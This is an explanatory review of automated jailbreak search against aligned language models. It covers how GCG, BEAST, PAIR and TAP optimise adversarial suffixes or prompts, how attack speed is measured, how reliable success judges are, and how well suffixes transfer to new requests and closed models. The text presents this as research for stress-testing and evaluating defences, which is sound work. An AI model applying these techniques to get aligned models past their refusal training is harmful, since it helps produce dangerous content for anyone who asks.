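# Attack speed and transferability in automated jailbreak search against aligned language models

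## What jailbreak search is, and what speed and transfer mean

Jailbreak search uses a program to find text that makes a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, some of it dangerous or abusive, so developers train them further to refuse requests for such material. A model with that training is called an aligned model. "Alignment" has broader meanings too, but this narrow one is common in work on attacks, and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

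People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-play, which is slow and depends on the writer's ingenuity. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) argues that models need realistic stress tests before anyone relies on them where safety matters. Human testing does not scale, and testers have to read a lot of toxic text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) points out that manual testing has also overlooked many automated attacks whose prompts look unnatural but work very well.

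Researchers also use automated attacks to test defences. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used one to test several simple safeguards, including a filter that flags improbable text. They proposed limiting the number of model evaluations available to the simulated attacker, arguing that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Speed therefore matters to defenders too. If they estimate that computation from a slow search, their estimate will be too high once someone publishes a faster one.

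### What the search optimises

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many searches leave the harmful request unchanged and add a string of tokens after it, called an adversarial suffix. A suffix is commonly 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of that length. The program cannot try them all, so it needs a score that shows which failed suffixes are closer to working.

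Zou and colleagues score a suffix by how likely it makes a compliant opening. They choose a phrase that begins "Sure, here is" and goes on to repeat the request, and they compute the probability that the model starts its answer that way. The target-string loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

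Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input of $n$ tokens, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the chosen phrase of $H$ tokens. A lower loss means the phrase is more likely. If the phrase has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, their product is 0.0072 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 4.9. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.0. The program can therefore rank the two suffixes even if neither produces a jailbreak.

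A good target phrase is an opening that names the request. A complete harmful answer would tie the suffix to a single wording and a single request. "Sure" alone is too loose, since a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would score well. The hope is that a model that has begun to comply will continue, but it does not always do so. Boreiko and colleagues found that Gemma-7b, an open model from Google, quickly reached high probabilities on the target and then often refused straight after it, at least when it ran under standing instructions to be safe. The loss is therefore only a proxy for success, and a search can keep lowering it without improving the prompt.

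### Access and the two kinds of transfer

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard slow search, needs the gradient of the loss, which estimates how the loss would change if one token replaced another. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, which anyone can get for an open model such as Llama 2 or Vicuna. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep their weights private, so outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read replies but can't compute the gradient.

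A gradient search needs a model's weights, so to attack a closed model, the target model, an attacker runs the search on an open one, the source model, and then tries the finished prompt on the target. Jain and colleagues point out that someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and so has little need of a jailbreak. This makes transfer more important, because jailbreaks are mainly useful against closed models, which a gradient search can reach only by transfer.

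A suffix optimised for one request on one model may also work on another model, or on other requests to the same model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) study both in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, and call them inter-model and intra-model transfer. Plainer names are cross-model and cross-prompt transfer. The table below shows invented results for three suffixes, each optimised for a different source request on the same source model.

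| Source request | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C | Tried on its own request, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a phishing email | works | works | refused | refused |
| B: a fake charity | works | refused | works | works |
| C: a libellous letter | refused | refused | works | refused |

Two of the three suffixes work on their own requests and their own model, which is a direct attack without transfer. The cross-prompt rate, taken from the other six cells on the source model, is three out of six. The cross-model rate, taken from the last column, is one out of three. The suffix for request B fails on its own request but works on both others. Ball and colleagues observed real suffixes that likewise failed on their own request and jailbroke others.

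A search can also look for a universal suffix, a single suffix meant for reuse that lowers the total loss over several requests. Success on those requests does not count as transfer, so a test of cross-prompt transfer needs requests that were not part of the search.

### Four units of speed

Wall-clock time is the most familiar measure of speed but the least portable, because it depends on the hardware. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents BEAST, a gradient-free search designed to finish within a minute on a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The same algorithm with the same prompt takes slightly more than a minute on a smaller card, the A5000.

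Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) measures an attack's computation independently of the hardware. Boreiko and colleagues estimate the FLOPs in a forward pass as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and they count the backward pass, which produces the gradient, as twice the forward pass. A model with 7 billion parameters processing 100 tokens therefore uses about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, or $4.2 \times 10^{12}$ with a gradient. Their total includes any helper models and judges that the attack uses, which matters for methods such as PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises prompts against another.

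A third unit is the query, one prompt sent to the model under attack. Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 queries per request, and capped PAIR at 90. PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna took 10 queries on average. Query counts leave out the computation PAIR needs to run the model that writes its prompts and the computation GCG needs to calculate gradients.

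Where the queries go also matters. GCG sends its quarter of a million queries to a source model, which can run on the attacker's own machine. If the suffix transfers, the closed target may receive only one prompt, and the company that runs it doesn't see the search. When PAIR attacks a closed model directly, all of its few dozen queries go to that company.

Methods also differ in how much money they cost. Sadasivan and colleagues rate computing efficiency and expense separately. They rate GCG as inefficient but cheap, since it runs on a local GPU without a paid outside service. They rate PAIR poorly on both, because they assume it needs paid access to GPT-4. Yet Chao and colleagues report that PAIR takes 34 seconds and costs less than 3 US cents per jailbreak on Vicuna. The two groups seem to have priced different set-ups, since the 2024 revision of the PAIR paper mainly uses Mixtral, an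 open model, to write the prompts.

All of these measure the resources needed to make a prompt. The resources needed per use can be quite different if the prompt is reusable. Suppose a two-hour search yields one suffix that works on 60 out of 100 requests. That is two minutes of search per success. A one-minute search that must be run again for every request, and succeeds half the time, also takes two minutes per success. The slower method matches the faster one only because its suffix transfers across prompts, and with a thousand requests it would need far less search time per success. Boreiko and colleagues note that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would even count as a zero-FLOP attack. They doubt that this would help attackers much in practice, since developers are likely to patch such prompts in newer models.

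### What a success rate measures

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as jailbreaks. The judge may be a person, a rule or another language model. An "attempt" usually means a whole request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an ASR is normally the fraction of goals achieved, and that researchers allow different numbers of tries per goal.

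The crudest judge looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared it with a language model judge that also rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data scored 96.0% with the first judge and 2.7% with the second. Of the 50 Vicuna replies the team read, 31 just translated the request back into English.

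A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the examples used to test it. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts, and found that the phrase-matching rule agreed with the experts on 56% of 300 examples. The earlier PAIR study (Chao and colleagues) had found 80% agreement for the same rule on 100 examples. The *JailbreakBench* set included 100 harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. A rule that treats every helpful answer as a jailbreak will get many of those wrong, which probably accounts for much of the drop.

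Judge errors do not cancel out. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measurement is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, which is respectable by the standards of the field. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate will average 14%, nearly three times too high. An attack that transfers rarely could look as if it transfers sometimes. The error can also vary between attacks: nonsense suffixes may confuse a model into rambling off topic, and judges tend to mistake some of that for compliance.

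Allowing more tries also raises the chance of success, even if the attack itself is no better. If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ tries succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. For an attack with a 20% chance per try, five tries give $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%.

That calculation assumes every request is equally hard. Suppose half the requests succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do. The single-try average is still 20%, but five tries raise it only to 46%. If the attack always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, extra tries add nothing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds this pattern in real data, where the chance that every try fails on any single problem shrinks exponentially with more tries, but the average over problems of mixed difficulty can improve much more slowly,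 as a power law.

Published studies differ in how many replies they sample and how they score them. Sadasivan and colleagues sample five replies to each prompt and count a jailbreak if any one of them lacks a refusal phrase, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues describe a GCG test that scored a single reply per request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) distinguishes a jailbreak's "strength", the average judge score over the sampled replies, from its "success", the highest score among them. A prompt that works once in ten samples scores low on strength but high on success.

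Finally, the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The models in that comparison had complied with between 31% and 52% of these requests without any attack. When the team gave Llama 2 each unaltered request fifty times, at a setting that makes replies very random, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. That result is partly due to repetition and partly due to the choice of requests, and a transfer study can accidentally include both effects. One remedy is to leave out requests that the target model answers without an attack, as Ball and colleagues do when they chart transfer.

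A direct comparison of GCG and BEAST changes both the algorithm and the amount of search. If the judge or the number of tries also differs, any of these could explain the result. A cleaner experiment would fix the source model, requests, judge, and number of tries, and vary only the amount of search per prompt, measured in a stated unit. It would then test the finished prompts on requests and models that weren't used in the search, to see whether less search means less transfer.

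## How slow and fast search methods work

GCG and BEAST both look for a suffix with a low target-string loss. GCG starts with a full-length suffix of filler tokens and edits it one token at a time, while BEAST starts with nothing and writes a suffix from left to right. PAIR and TAP work with whole prompts in ordinary language and don't compute the loss.

### GCG edits a complete suffix

A 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token changes, since any of 32,000 tokens could go in each position. Scoring them all would take about 640,000 forward passes, and the program would have to repeat this after every change. Zou and colleagues instead use the gradient to make a shortlist. The program represents the token in each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how each possible replacement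 would change the loss. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the estimates for all 20 positions.

The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only for ranking. One step of the search goes like this:

1. For each position, keep the 256 replacements that the gradient ranks highest. This leaves 5,120 possible changes.
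2. Pick 512 of them at random, and make 512 copies of the suffix with one change each.
3. Run the model on every copy to compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the copy with the lowest loss, and start the next step from it.

Zou and colleagues run 500 steps. Each step changes one token, so each position changes about 25 times on average, and later steps can replace early choices. The published algorithm keeps the best of the 512 copies even if it is worse than the suffix it came from, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

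GCG closely resembles an older method, AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG tries them across all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step and tried to make Vicuna produce exact harmful sentences. GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%, so the number of candidates does not reliably indicate how effective a search is.

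To find a universal suffix, the program gives each request its own target phrase and adds up the losses. It also adds up the gradients, after limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates the ranking. The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with all the requests together.

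They include several models in the same way, by summing the losses across them. Adding the gradients is simple if the models split text into the same tokens, as the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna do. But the number of forward passes grows quickly. With 25 requests and two models, each candidate eventually needs 50, so a 500-step run could need as many as 12.8 million. That is 256,000 per request and model, the same as for an ordinary suffix.

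### BEAST writes a suffix from left to right

BEAST first gives the model the request and samples a few tokens from the model's probability distribution for the next token. Each sampled token starts a candidate suffix. The candidates kept at any time form the beam, and their number is the beam width, $k$.

At each later step, Sadasivan and colleagues have the model generate $k$ different next tokens for each suffix in the beam. This gives $k \times k$ candidates, each one token longer than before. The program scores them all and keeps the best $k$. With a beam width of 3, for example, three suffixes become nine candidates, and the program keeps three. A run usually stops at 40 tokens and returns the best suffix found at any length.

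BEAST scores each candidate by the perplexity of the target phrase, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. For a single request, this ranks candidates in the same order as the target-string loss. BEAST uses no gradient, but it needs the model's next-token probabilities and the probability of the target phrase, so like GCG it can attack most closed models only by transfer.

Unlike GCG, BEAST never changes a token once it has added it, so it can drop a bad suffix but can't repair it. A wider beam partly makes up for this by keeping more candidate suffixes.

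Beam width also controls the running time. In the first version of the BEAST paper, a width of 3 jailbroke Vicuna-7B on 66% of requests in 10 seconds each, and a width of 15 jailbroke it on 98% in 2.65 minutes each. The one-minute results on 7-billion-parameter models also used a width of 15, so those runs must have stopped well before 40 tokens. For one-minute attacks on Vicuna-13B, which is slower to run, Sadasivan and colleagues reduced the width to 9 because a width of 15 produced too few tokens in that time.

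Wider beams make the suffix harder to read. The program samples without repeats, so at a width of 15 it must consider 15 different next tokens. Some of these will be unlikely, and an odd one may then score highest. Against a filter that blocks improbable text, success at width 15 fell from 98% to 70%, and a width of 7 gave the best results. Sadasivan and colleagues also tried letting the model write most of the suffix freely and applying the search only to every second, third, fourth or fifth token. The text became more natural and success stayed between 84% and 100%, but the time rose from 2.58 minutes to as much as 5.57.

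To propose tokens that suit several requests at once, BEAST adds up the model's raw next-token scores across the requests for each suffix in the beam, then turns the totals into one set of probabilities. Adding raw scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 after the first request and 0.001 after the second, while another has 0.05 after both. The products are 0.0005 and 0.0025, so BEAST is five times as likely to propose the second token. It then scores each candidate by its total loss over the requests. It uses all the requests from the start, whereas GCG adds them gradually.

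When BEAST attacks several models at once, it adds up their perplexities. This is slightly different from adding up their losses, because perplexity rises exponentially with loss. Reducing the average loss per token from 3 to 2.5 lowers perplexity by 7.9, while reducing it from 1 to 0.5 lowers perplexity by only 1.1. BEAST's total therefore gives more weight to models with higher loss.

### Counting candidates and measuring time

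BEAST does not score its first token, so a 40-token suffix takes 39 rounds of scoring. The totals below are for one request and one model.

| Search | Candidates per step | Scoring steps | Total candidates | GCG total ÷ this total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 500 | 256,000 | 1 |
| BEAST, width 15 | 225 | 39 | 8,775 | 29 |
| BEAST, width 3 | 9 | 39 | 351 | 729 |

Sadasivan and colleagues describe BEAST as 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks, and 29 falls within that range, though probably by coincidence. They do not show how they calculated the range, and it already appeared in the first version of their paper, which had no GCG runs. It seems to come from AutoDAN-2, another gradient search, which tries to keep its suffixes readable and appears in both versions. In the later version, AutoDAN-2 takes 66 minutes per request with no time limit, 25 times as long as BEAST's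 2.65 minutes and 66 times as long as a one-minute run. The paper gives GCG's results only under limits of one and two minutes, and for those tests the team set GCG to 200 steps rather than 500.

Chao and colleagues report that a full GCG run takes 1.8 hours per request on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, with Vicuna-13B as the target. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed single steps on the same kind of card, and their timings imply about 40 minutes for 500 steps on Vicuna-7B. That is 15 times as long as BEAST takes at width 15. BEAST ran on a slower card, so the gap would probably be larger on equal hardware.

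Even within one method, clock time does not grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Increasing BEAST's width from 3 to 15 produces 25 times as many candidates but takes only about 16 times as long, probably because a graphics card works more efficiently on large batches. The candidate count also leaves out the gradient that GCG computes at every step and the model runs that BEAST needs to get next-token probabilities for each suffix in the beam.

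Evaluating the same number of candidates can also take longer on one model than on another of the same size. Zhao and colleagues measured 4.8 seconds per GCG step on Vicuna-7B and 9.2 seconds on Llama-2-7B. Llama 2 also used nearly twice as many FLOPs per step, which suggests that its inputs were longer.

### PAIR and TAP have a language model write the prompts

PAIR gives an attacker model instructions that explain the task and include example prompts. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply to decide whether it is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without the earlier failed attempts.

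Chao and colleagues run 30 of these conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds. They found most jailbreaks in the first or second round. Performance got worse in conversations of more than 50 rounds because the attacker began repeating itself. PAIR therefore mostly tries many different openings and refines each only a little.

Much of PAIR's success depends on the instructions given to its attacker model. Removing the example prompts from them cut the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%. The instructions describe three styles (role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority), and role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks found in the main Vicuna test. PAIR needs few queries partly because people had already worked out what tends to succeed, and query counts don't include that effort.

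Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR into a branching search called TAP. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as beam search over prompts, which makes it a relative of BEAST that works with whole prompts instead of tokens. In each round:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model removes those that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request.
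3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10.
4. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise the ten best prompts go on to the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with and without two of its parts. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries, probably because off-topic prompts can displace useful ones among the ten survivors. With only one variation per prompt, success dropped to 48%, even though the team repeated that search up to 40 times per request to compensate for its smaller size.

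These averages, like PAIR's, don't count calls to the helper models. A TAP search that never succeeds can generate up to 340 prompts: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight. The attacker writes each prompt and the evaluator checks it. Each prompt that passes needs a reply from the target and then a second call to the evaluator. Every query to the target therefore involves at least three calls to other models, and the evaluator in the main experiments was GPT-4, a paid model. Removing a prompt early saves a query to the target but not the calls used to write and check the prompt.

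A single query in PAIR or TAP also takes longer than a single candidate in GCG. GCG scores a candidate by running the model once over the suffix and a target phrase it already has. In PAIR and TAP, the target model generates up to 150 tokens one at a time, and the attacker model also takes time to generate its output. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR needed 366 MB of CPU memory, compared with 72 GB of GPU memory for GCG. But PAIR's language models ran on other companies' servers, so its figure reflects the hardware an attacker needs to own, not the computation the attack uses.

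### Faster versions of GCG

The simplest way to speed up GCG is to run fewer steps or score fewer candidates per step. A more careful way is to use a small model to filter the candidates before the large model scores them. Zhao and colleagues' version, called probe sampling, uses GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as the small model.

GPT-2 scores all 512 candidates in a step, while the large model scores a random 32 of them. The program compares how the two models rank those 32. If the rankings agree closely, it passes only a handful of GPT-2's top-ranked candidates to the large model. If they disagree, it passes up to 64. At the average level of agreement, the large model scores about 67 candidates instead of 512. On Llama 2, the total FLOPs fell by a factor of 5 and the time per step by a factor of 3.5, from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. Adding simulated annealing, a standard technique that sometimes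 accepts a worse candidate, reduced the time per step to 1.6 seconds.

Success on Llama 2 rose from 69% to 81% with probe sampling alone, which is odd because the method checks fewer candidates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness helps the search, and their agreement score offers some support. By the paper's formula, two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average, and GPT-2 scored 0.45. If the program used that formula, GPT-2 was no better than chance at picking good candidates, and the speed-up came from scoring fewer of them, chosen more or less at random. If the program used the ordinary rank correlation, on which unrelated rankings score 0, then 0.45 means moderate agreement and GPT-2 did help.

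They also measured cross-model transfer by testing suffixes made on Llama 2 against two other open models. These tests used the refusal-phrase judge and probe sampling without annealing.

| Search on Llama 2 | Llama 2 itself | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 89% | 86% |
| Probe sampling with GPT-2 | 85% | 92% | 83% |
| Same, with a much smaller shortlist | 60% | 77% | 74% |
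| Probe sampling with Flan-T5 | 57% | 78% | 69% |

The faster search kept most of its transfer when it also worked well on Llama 2, and lost some when it didn't. Two things make the table weaker evidence than it looks. The GCG figure for Llama 2 matches the result for the main test set, while the probe-sampling figures match results for a separate tuning set, so the rows may not cover the same requests. Mistral-7B also refuses relatively little. Sadasivan and colleagues found that it complied with 43% of requests from the same collection without any suffix, although they allowed five tries.

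*Faster-GCG* (2024) improves the gradient search. It reports about eight times the sampling efficiency of GCG and a sevenfold cut in wall-clock time, with a larger advantage when each step has fewer candidates. Its suffixes also succeeded more often than GCG's on every closed model tested, so a faster algorithm need not transfer worse. The result doesn't show whether optimising less would hurt transfer, because Faster-GCG also reached lower losses than GCG for the same budget.

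A different approach moves the cost to an earlier stage, by training a model that can then write suffixes for new requests almost immediately.

### Why more search might help or hurt transfer

A longer search is more likely to find a rare, strong suffix. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 would make a strong suffix, and a program draws candidates independently. The chance of finding at least one is about 3% with 351 draws and 58% with 8,775, and success is almost certain with 256,000. Real searches do not draw independently, since each step builds on the last, but they benefit from searching longer in a similar way.

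A suffix that makes the source model very likely to comply may also transfer better. If a suffix only just gets the source model to comply, a small difference in another model could be enough to bring back the refusal. *Faster-GCG* similarly attributes its transfer results to better optimisation. Sadasivan and colleagues likewise found that a wider beam improved BEAST's results on requests it had not searched on.

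The opposing argument is that a long search can hurt transfer because it minimizes only the source model's loss. Some changes that lower this loss will also work on other models, while others will exploit quirks of the source. Suppose one token in a suffix lowers the loss by 0.3 on both the source and the target, and GCG finds a replacement that lowers it by 0.5 on the source but has no effect on the target. GCG makes the swap because it improves the source loss by 0.2, even though the target loss gets worse by 0.3. A long search has many chances to make such swaps. Zou and colleagues themselves warn that running for many steps can overfit a suffix to the source models.

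Transfer declines only when the search replaces an improvement shared across models with one specific to the source model, as in the example. If the search accumulated both kinds of improvement, transfer would keep rising, though more slowly than success on the source. Such replacements are most likely late in a run, when the easy shared improvements have already been found.

Summing the loss over several models discourages such trades. If a second source model behaves like the target, the original token is worth 0.6 in total and the replacement only 0.5, so GCG would keep the original. Summing over requests helps for the same reason. A long search on many models and requests could therefore transfer well even if an equally long search on one model and one request overfits, and the best number of steps will depend on how varied the models and requests are.

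The fast methods also produce different text from GCG, which can use any token. BEAST is limited to fairly likely tokens, and PAIR and TAP write ordinary sentences. Chao and colleagues argue that meaningful prompts transfer better because models trained on similar data share the weaknesses that such prompts exploit. In their tests, 27% of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues, using an earlier version of GPT-4 and a different judge, found that 8 of 47 PAIR prompts and 7 of 49 TAP prompts transferred, so TAP's more elaborate search gave no clear gain. If PAIR's prompts transfer better than GCG's, it may be mainly because of how they are written, not because PAIR's search is short.

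## What the authors of GCG and BEAST reported

In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues believed they were the first to show that automatically generated universal jailbreaks transfer reliably to a wide range of language models. Sadasivan and colleagues did not list transfer among the contributions in the first version of their BEAST paper. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 adds tests on new requests and new models, and the BEAST figures below come from it.

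Outsiders can't repeat either paper's tests on closed models exactly, because those models are no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the GPT-3.5 version that Zou and colleagues attacked was shut down in September 2024, and their GPT-4 version in March 2026. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 Turbo and the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo model for shutdown in October 2026, and its later list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates of November 2024 for Claude Instant 1 and July 2025 for Claude 2.

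### GCG on new requests to the same model

Both papers use requests from AdvBench, a collection by Zou and colleagues that includes 500 harmful instructions. In their first transfer test, Zou and colleagues optimised one universal suffix on 25 requests to a single model and tried it on 100 other requests. They ran AutoPrompt, the older gradient search, in the same way. For comparison, they also attacked 100 requests with a new suffix for each.

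| Source model and search | Separate suffix for each request | Universal suffix, 25 search requests | Universal suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

The universal suffixes worked almost as often on new requests as on the requests used to find them. AutoPrompt did badly on Llama 2 because its suffix rarely worked even on the original requests, but it did as well as GCG on Vicuna. A weaker search can evidently find a suffix that transfers across prompts if the model is easy enough to attack.

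GCG's universal suffix also had a higher success rate on Llama 2 than its suffixes tailored to single requests (84% against 56%), even though it was tested on requests that the search had not used. Searching on 25 requests may have ruled out suffixes that work for only one, and it also used up to 25 times as many forward passes per step. However, the 84% comes from a single suffix, and a second search might have found a much better or worse one.

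### GCG on closed models

For the cross-model test, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the open chat models Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, using different random seeds. They optimised a third on four open chat models, the same two plus two Guanaco models. Each search used 25 requests and 500 steps, and the team kept the suffix with the lowest loss, although transfer in the four-model run had begun to fall by then.

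"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested the GCG suffixes on 388 requests that were not used to optimize them. The suffixes were not optimized on GPT-4 either, so a success on GPT-4 required transfer to both a new request and a new model.

| Added to the request | Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
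| Nothing | none | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | none | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, the better of two | Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | Vicuna and Guanaco | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble: any success among the four | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

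Claude-1 is Claude Instant 1, and PaLM-2 is a Google model. PaLM-2 had eight chances to answer each prompt and the others had one.

The highest figures come from the ensemble, which counts a request as a success if any of the three separate suffixes or the joined one works. No separate suffix exceeded 47.4% on GPT-3.5 or 34.5% on GPT-4. The paper's text gives slightly different ensemble figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining the difference.

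The ensemble gained less on GPT-4 than it would have if the suffixes had succeeded independently. In that case, the better Vicuna suffix, the four-model suffix and the joined one would together have succeeded on about 65% of requests ($1 - 0.655 \times 0.709 \times 0.758$), even without the fourth, but all four reached only 46.9%. They must often have worked on the same requests, so part of the apparent transfer probably reflects how firmly GPT-4 refused each request.

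Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues found that the long string confused GPT-4, which more often replied with a request for clarification.

Adding the Guanaco models raised success on Claude-1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. The drop on GPT-4 is 21 requests out of 388. Differences nearly that large would be fairly common by chance even if the two suffixes were equally good, and the comparison favors the Vicuna figure because it is the better of two.

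The jump on Claude-1 is far too large for that explanation, and its cause is unclear. Sadasivan and colleagues later found that Guanaco-7B complied with 93% of harmful requests without any suffix, so including it gives a search few extra refusals to overcome. The more varied source models may have made the suffix more general, or the third search may have done better by chance. Three searches are too few to tell.

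The choice of source model could also explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable. Vicuna's developers trained it on replies from ChatGPT, and research on image classifiers has found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and one trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues therefore warned against reading Claude-2's low score as proof that newer models were generally safer. The ensemble succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests to Claude-2, which had refused all of them without a suffix.

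### BEAST under a time limit

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked the first 100 AdvBench requests, with a separate suffix for each, and ran BEAST and the competing methods on the same graphics card. BEAST's success rate on Vicuna-7B was 66% in a 10-second run, 89% after one minute, and 98% in a full 2.65-minute run. The table compares BEAST with GCG on the models that refused requests often enough to make the attack informative.

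| Model | No suffix | BEAST, 1 minute | GCG, 1 minute | BEAST, 2 minutes | GCG, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 58% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 26% | 93% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 72% | 87% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 1% | 12% | 7% |

The other three models, Guanaco-7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-7B, complied with 93% to 99% of requests without an attack, so their near-perfect scores reveal little.

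BEAST's lead over GCG is large after one minute but much smaller after two, except on Vicuna-13B. The paper's abstract compares BEAST's 89% success rate in one minute with a gradient-based attack (AutoDAN-2) that takes over an hour to reach 70%. GCG reached 92% on the same model in two minutes. At the 4.8 seconds per step that Zhao and colleagues measured on a faster GPU, two minutes would cover only about 25 of GCG's usual 500 steps. Most of a full GCG run may therefore be unnecessary for a direct attack on Vicuna, at least when one success in five replies is enough.

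Llama 2, which has firmer refusals, resisted both methods. BEAST was quick but rarely succeeded, whereas Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for full GCG runs on individual requests. BEAST's few successes included almost every request for fake news, and the published example is an April Fools' story about a candidate who faked an alien invasion.

BEAST also checked its refusal-phrase judge against human ratings. Paid workers read 50 of Vicuna-7B's replies, with five people judging each one, and considered the model jailbroken 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the automatic judge. The similar rates are reassuring for direct attacks on Vicuna, but BEAST did not report a similar check for the transfer tests.

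### BEAST on new requests

To test whether suffixes transfer across prompts, Sadasivan and colleagues made two universal suffixes for each model, using ten requests for each suffix, and tried both on 80 other requests. They repeated the experiment with a narrower beam.

| Model | Beam width | Search requests | New requests | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 10 | 90% | 79% | 11 |
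| Vicuna-7B | 15 | 95% | 84% | 11 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| Vicuna-13B | 15 | 80% | 68% | 12 |

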